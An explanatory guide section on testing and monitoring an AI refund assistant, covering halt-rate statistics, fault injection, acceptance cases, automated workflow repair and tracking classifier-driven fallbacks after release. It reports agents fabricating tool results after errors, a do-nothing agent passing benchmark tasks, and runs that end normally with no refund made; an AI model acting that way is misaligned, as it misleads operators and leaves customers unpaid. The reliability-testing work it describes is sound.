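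Some prompt changes have no effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, noticed a plausible but wrong value in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The test covered only one wording and one model, but a team might add an instruction like this and assume it works.

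### How many clean runs are enough

After a repair, the engineer wants to know how high the halt rate could still be if no run has halted. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, answer the same question for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. The 95% upper bound is the halt rate p at which the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

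(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound on the halt rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Sixty test runs without a halt rule out halt rates above roughly 5%, and 300 rule out rates above roughly 1%. Even after 300 clean runs, a shop that processes 1,000 refunds a day could still have about ten halts a day.

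If one of the 60 runs halts, the bound rises to 7.7%, and it takes a total of 93 runs with only one halt to bring it down to 5%. The shop should choose the number of runs and the permitted number of halts beforehand, because repeated testing eventually produces a batch with no halts by chance. If the halt rate is 5% and the shop tries ten repairs that have no effect, testing each with 60 runs, there is a 38% chance that at least one will pass.

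The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the engineer runs ten saved orders 30 times each, and whether a run halts depends entirely on which order it processes. The 300 clean runs then provide only as much evidence as ten independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

The runs must also represent live work. If only 15 of the 300 orders have the old record format, the bound for that format is 18%. If old-format orders are much more common in live work than in the test, the overall bound of 1% doesn't apply to live work.

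Finally, the test must be able to detect a halt. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A test that counts only server errors would miss every refusal, and one that ends after five steps would miss a halt at step nine.

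### A test under operating conditions

Many agent projects have few tests of this kind. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered areas such as security, speed or resilience to failures, and most of those were about security. They add that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs.

The shop can design its own test around the conditions that a conversational test leaves out. It should use the live preamble, tools and length limits, keep the guards switched on, and let every task run to its end against a test copy of the payment system. The cases might include these:

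| Case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund with the note "volume is killing my ears" | The customer receives the refund |
| Old-format order with the price in cents | The customer receives 89.00 |
| The payment tool times out once | The customer receives exactly one refund |
| The payment tool stays down | The assistant stops and passes the case to a person |
| The order record arrives without a price | The assistant asks for the price or passes the case on, and pays nothing |
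| Refund above the limit for automatic payments | The run stops for approval |
| Order delivered 45 days ago, with a 30-day return period | The assistant declines and pays nothing |

The last four cases should end without a refund, and the shop should report them separately because an assistant that does nothing would seem to handle several of them well, though it would fail all of the first three. Adaline Labs' *Building AI Agents That Don't Break in Production* cites research in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, presumably because leaving the bookings unchanged was correct in those cases. Repeating each case several times and reporting pass^k would show whether the assistant handles it reliably.

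The engineer can inject faults with a small program that sits between the harness and the tools and sometimes replaces a real result with a faulty one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed results and contradictory evidence, and sets the chance of a fault at each tool step between 0% and 50%. It uses the same random seeds for every method it compares, so that none gets an easier set of faults. Longer tasks have more faults because the chance applies at each step.

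The agent has no way to notice some injected faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invent a result even after a visible error, but a truncated result comes with no error message. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, too late or never. Suppose the order lookup returns 98.00 instead of 89.00. If the assistant later reads the correct price on the invoice and still refunds 98.00, it has missed a contradiction. If nothing else it reads contains the price, the shop needs a check outside the model to catch the error.

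### What fault-injection studies have found

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents under several kinds of stress at once. It describes reliability as a function R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of attempts that must all succeed, ε is how heavily the instructions are reworded, and λ is how often tools fail. Gupta ran each of 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping twice under each condition, and judged success by the final state of the records.

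Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original instructions and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested, which included distracting details and corrections. With rewording and tool faults together, it succeeded 84.0% of the time. The largest drop in these results is about 13 percentage points, although Gupta writes that single-attempt scores overstate reliability by 20–40%.

Rate limits seemed to cause more failures than timeouts, with agents succeeding in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% of runs with timeouts. At 80 runs each, that is five failures against one, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, Gupta observed that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error instead of trying again, and the shop can easily test whether its own agent does this. The two models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are both old.

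An agent can also finish a run and do the work badly. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on problems reported in 1,774 public projects for MCP servers, which connect models to tools. They gave two open models 25 tasks in three harnesses and ran each combination three times. They also ran every task with the injection software connected but inactive, to check that the software wasn't causing problems.

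Without faults, the agents completed 95% to 100% of their runs, depending on the model and harness. With faults, they still completed 88% to 97%, but the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Unfinished runs score zero, but the score also fell by 57% among tasks that finished both with and without faults. A test that counted only halted runs would have missed most of this decline. The larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, handled faults no better than the one with 20 billion.

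These conditions were harsher than those of an ordinary working day. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, partly because people are more likely to report a fault that persists. No agent can do much with a tool that never works, and a low score may sometimes mean only that the agent lacked the information it needed. A language model also assigned the scores. But a repair based on retries can't fix permanent faults, so the shop's test should include some.

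### Automated repair

Software that has diagnosed a failure can also propose a repair. The system that Ma and colleagues built for workflows identifies the faulty step and chooses one of 16 causes, each with a matching type of repair. For example, it adds a format check if an answer is badly formatted. It can insert, remove, replace, append or swap steps, and it screens each proposed repair before running it.

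In one case, a question-answering workflow crashed on overlong questions. The first proposed repair added a length check but left the next step connected to the unchecked input. The screening rejected that repair, and the second one worked. Of the repairs that the screening rejected in the full test, 99.7% failed when the researchers ran them. The screening caught 84.6% of all the bad repairs.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed to its success on 443 failures:

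| Version | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.3% |
| Without the list of causes | 53.5% |
| Without the matching repairs | 60.2% |
| Without records of earlier attempts | 41.7% |

Without the list of causes, the system still located the faulty step in 80.2% of cases, compared with 84.4% for the complete system. But once it found the step, it named the right cause only 54.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the complete system. Knowing the cause of a failure therefore seems to help more than knowing only where it happened. Learning from earlier attempts made an even larger difference, so diagnosis doesn't account for all of the system's success.

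The 71.3% may overstate how many repairs would last. The system accepts a repair when the changed workflow runs successfully on the original inputs, and otherwise tries again. If a workflow fails 60% of the time and the system tries three useless changes, running each once, there is a 78% chance that at least one will pass. Before the shop used such a repair, the engineer would still need to run the repaired workflow repeatedly on new orders, then remove the repair and see whether the halt returned.

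### What to watch after release

Google's *Testing for Reliability* notes that passing tests doesn't prove a system is reliable. Data from live use can supplement the tests. Google also advises that a team making many changes quickly may need to pause while new data accumulates. If the shop changes its prompt, returns form and model in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new halt.

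The shop should count each outcome separately. Here are hypothetical figures for two weeks with 10,000 refund requests each, with a revision of the provider's classifier in between:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model completed the refund | 9,600 | 9,150 |
| Fallback model completed the refund | 150 | 600 |
| Refusal, with no fallback answer | 20 | 20 |
| Correct stop, for approval or under the returns policy | 180 | 180 |
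| Run ended normally, but the payment system has no refund | 30 | 30 |
| Server error ended the run | 20 | 20 |

Server errors stayed at 0.2%, and the share of completed refunds stayed at 97.5%. Only the separate count of fallbacks shows that a guard is now stopping the requested model four times as often. If the fallback model ran short of capacity, many of those 600 refunds would halt. The cases in the fifth row are also easy to miss, because the shop can find them only by comparing its traces with the payment system.

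An alarm needs a threshold that ordinary variation rarely reaches. At the earlier rate, a day with 1,000 requests would have about 15 fallbacks. If fallbacks occur independently, a threshold of 27 would cause a false alarm about once a year. The new rate would produce about 60 a day, so the alarm would go off on the first day.

A rise in fallbacks may mean that the classifier changed or that customers started writing different things. Providers can revise their classifiers without changing the model's name or version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. To tell which explanation is right, the shop can send the same saved requests every day with the fallback turned off. If refusals of those requests rise too, the classifier has probably changed. If refusals rise only in live use, the engineer should compare recent customer messages with older ones.

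The daily set should also include requests that ought to be blocked, because a revision that reduces false alarms may let some of them through. Whenever the engineer explains a new halt, the shop can add that case to its acceptance test and rerun the test before the next change to the prompt, tools or model.
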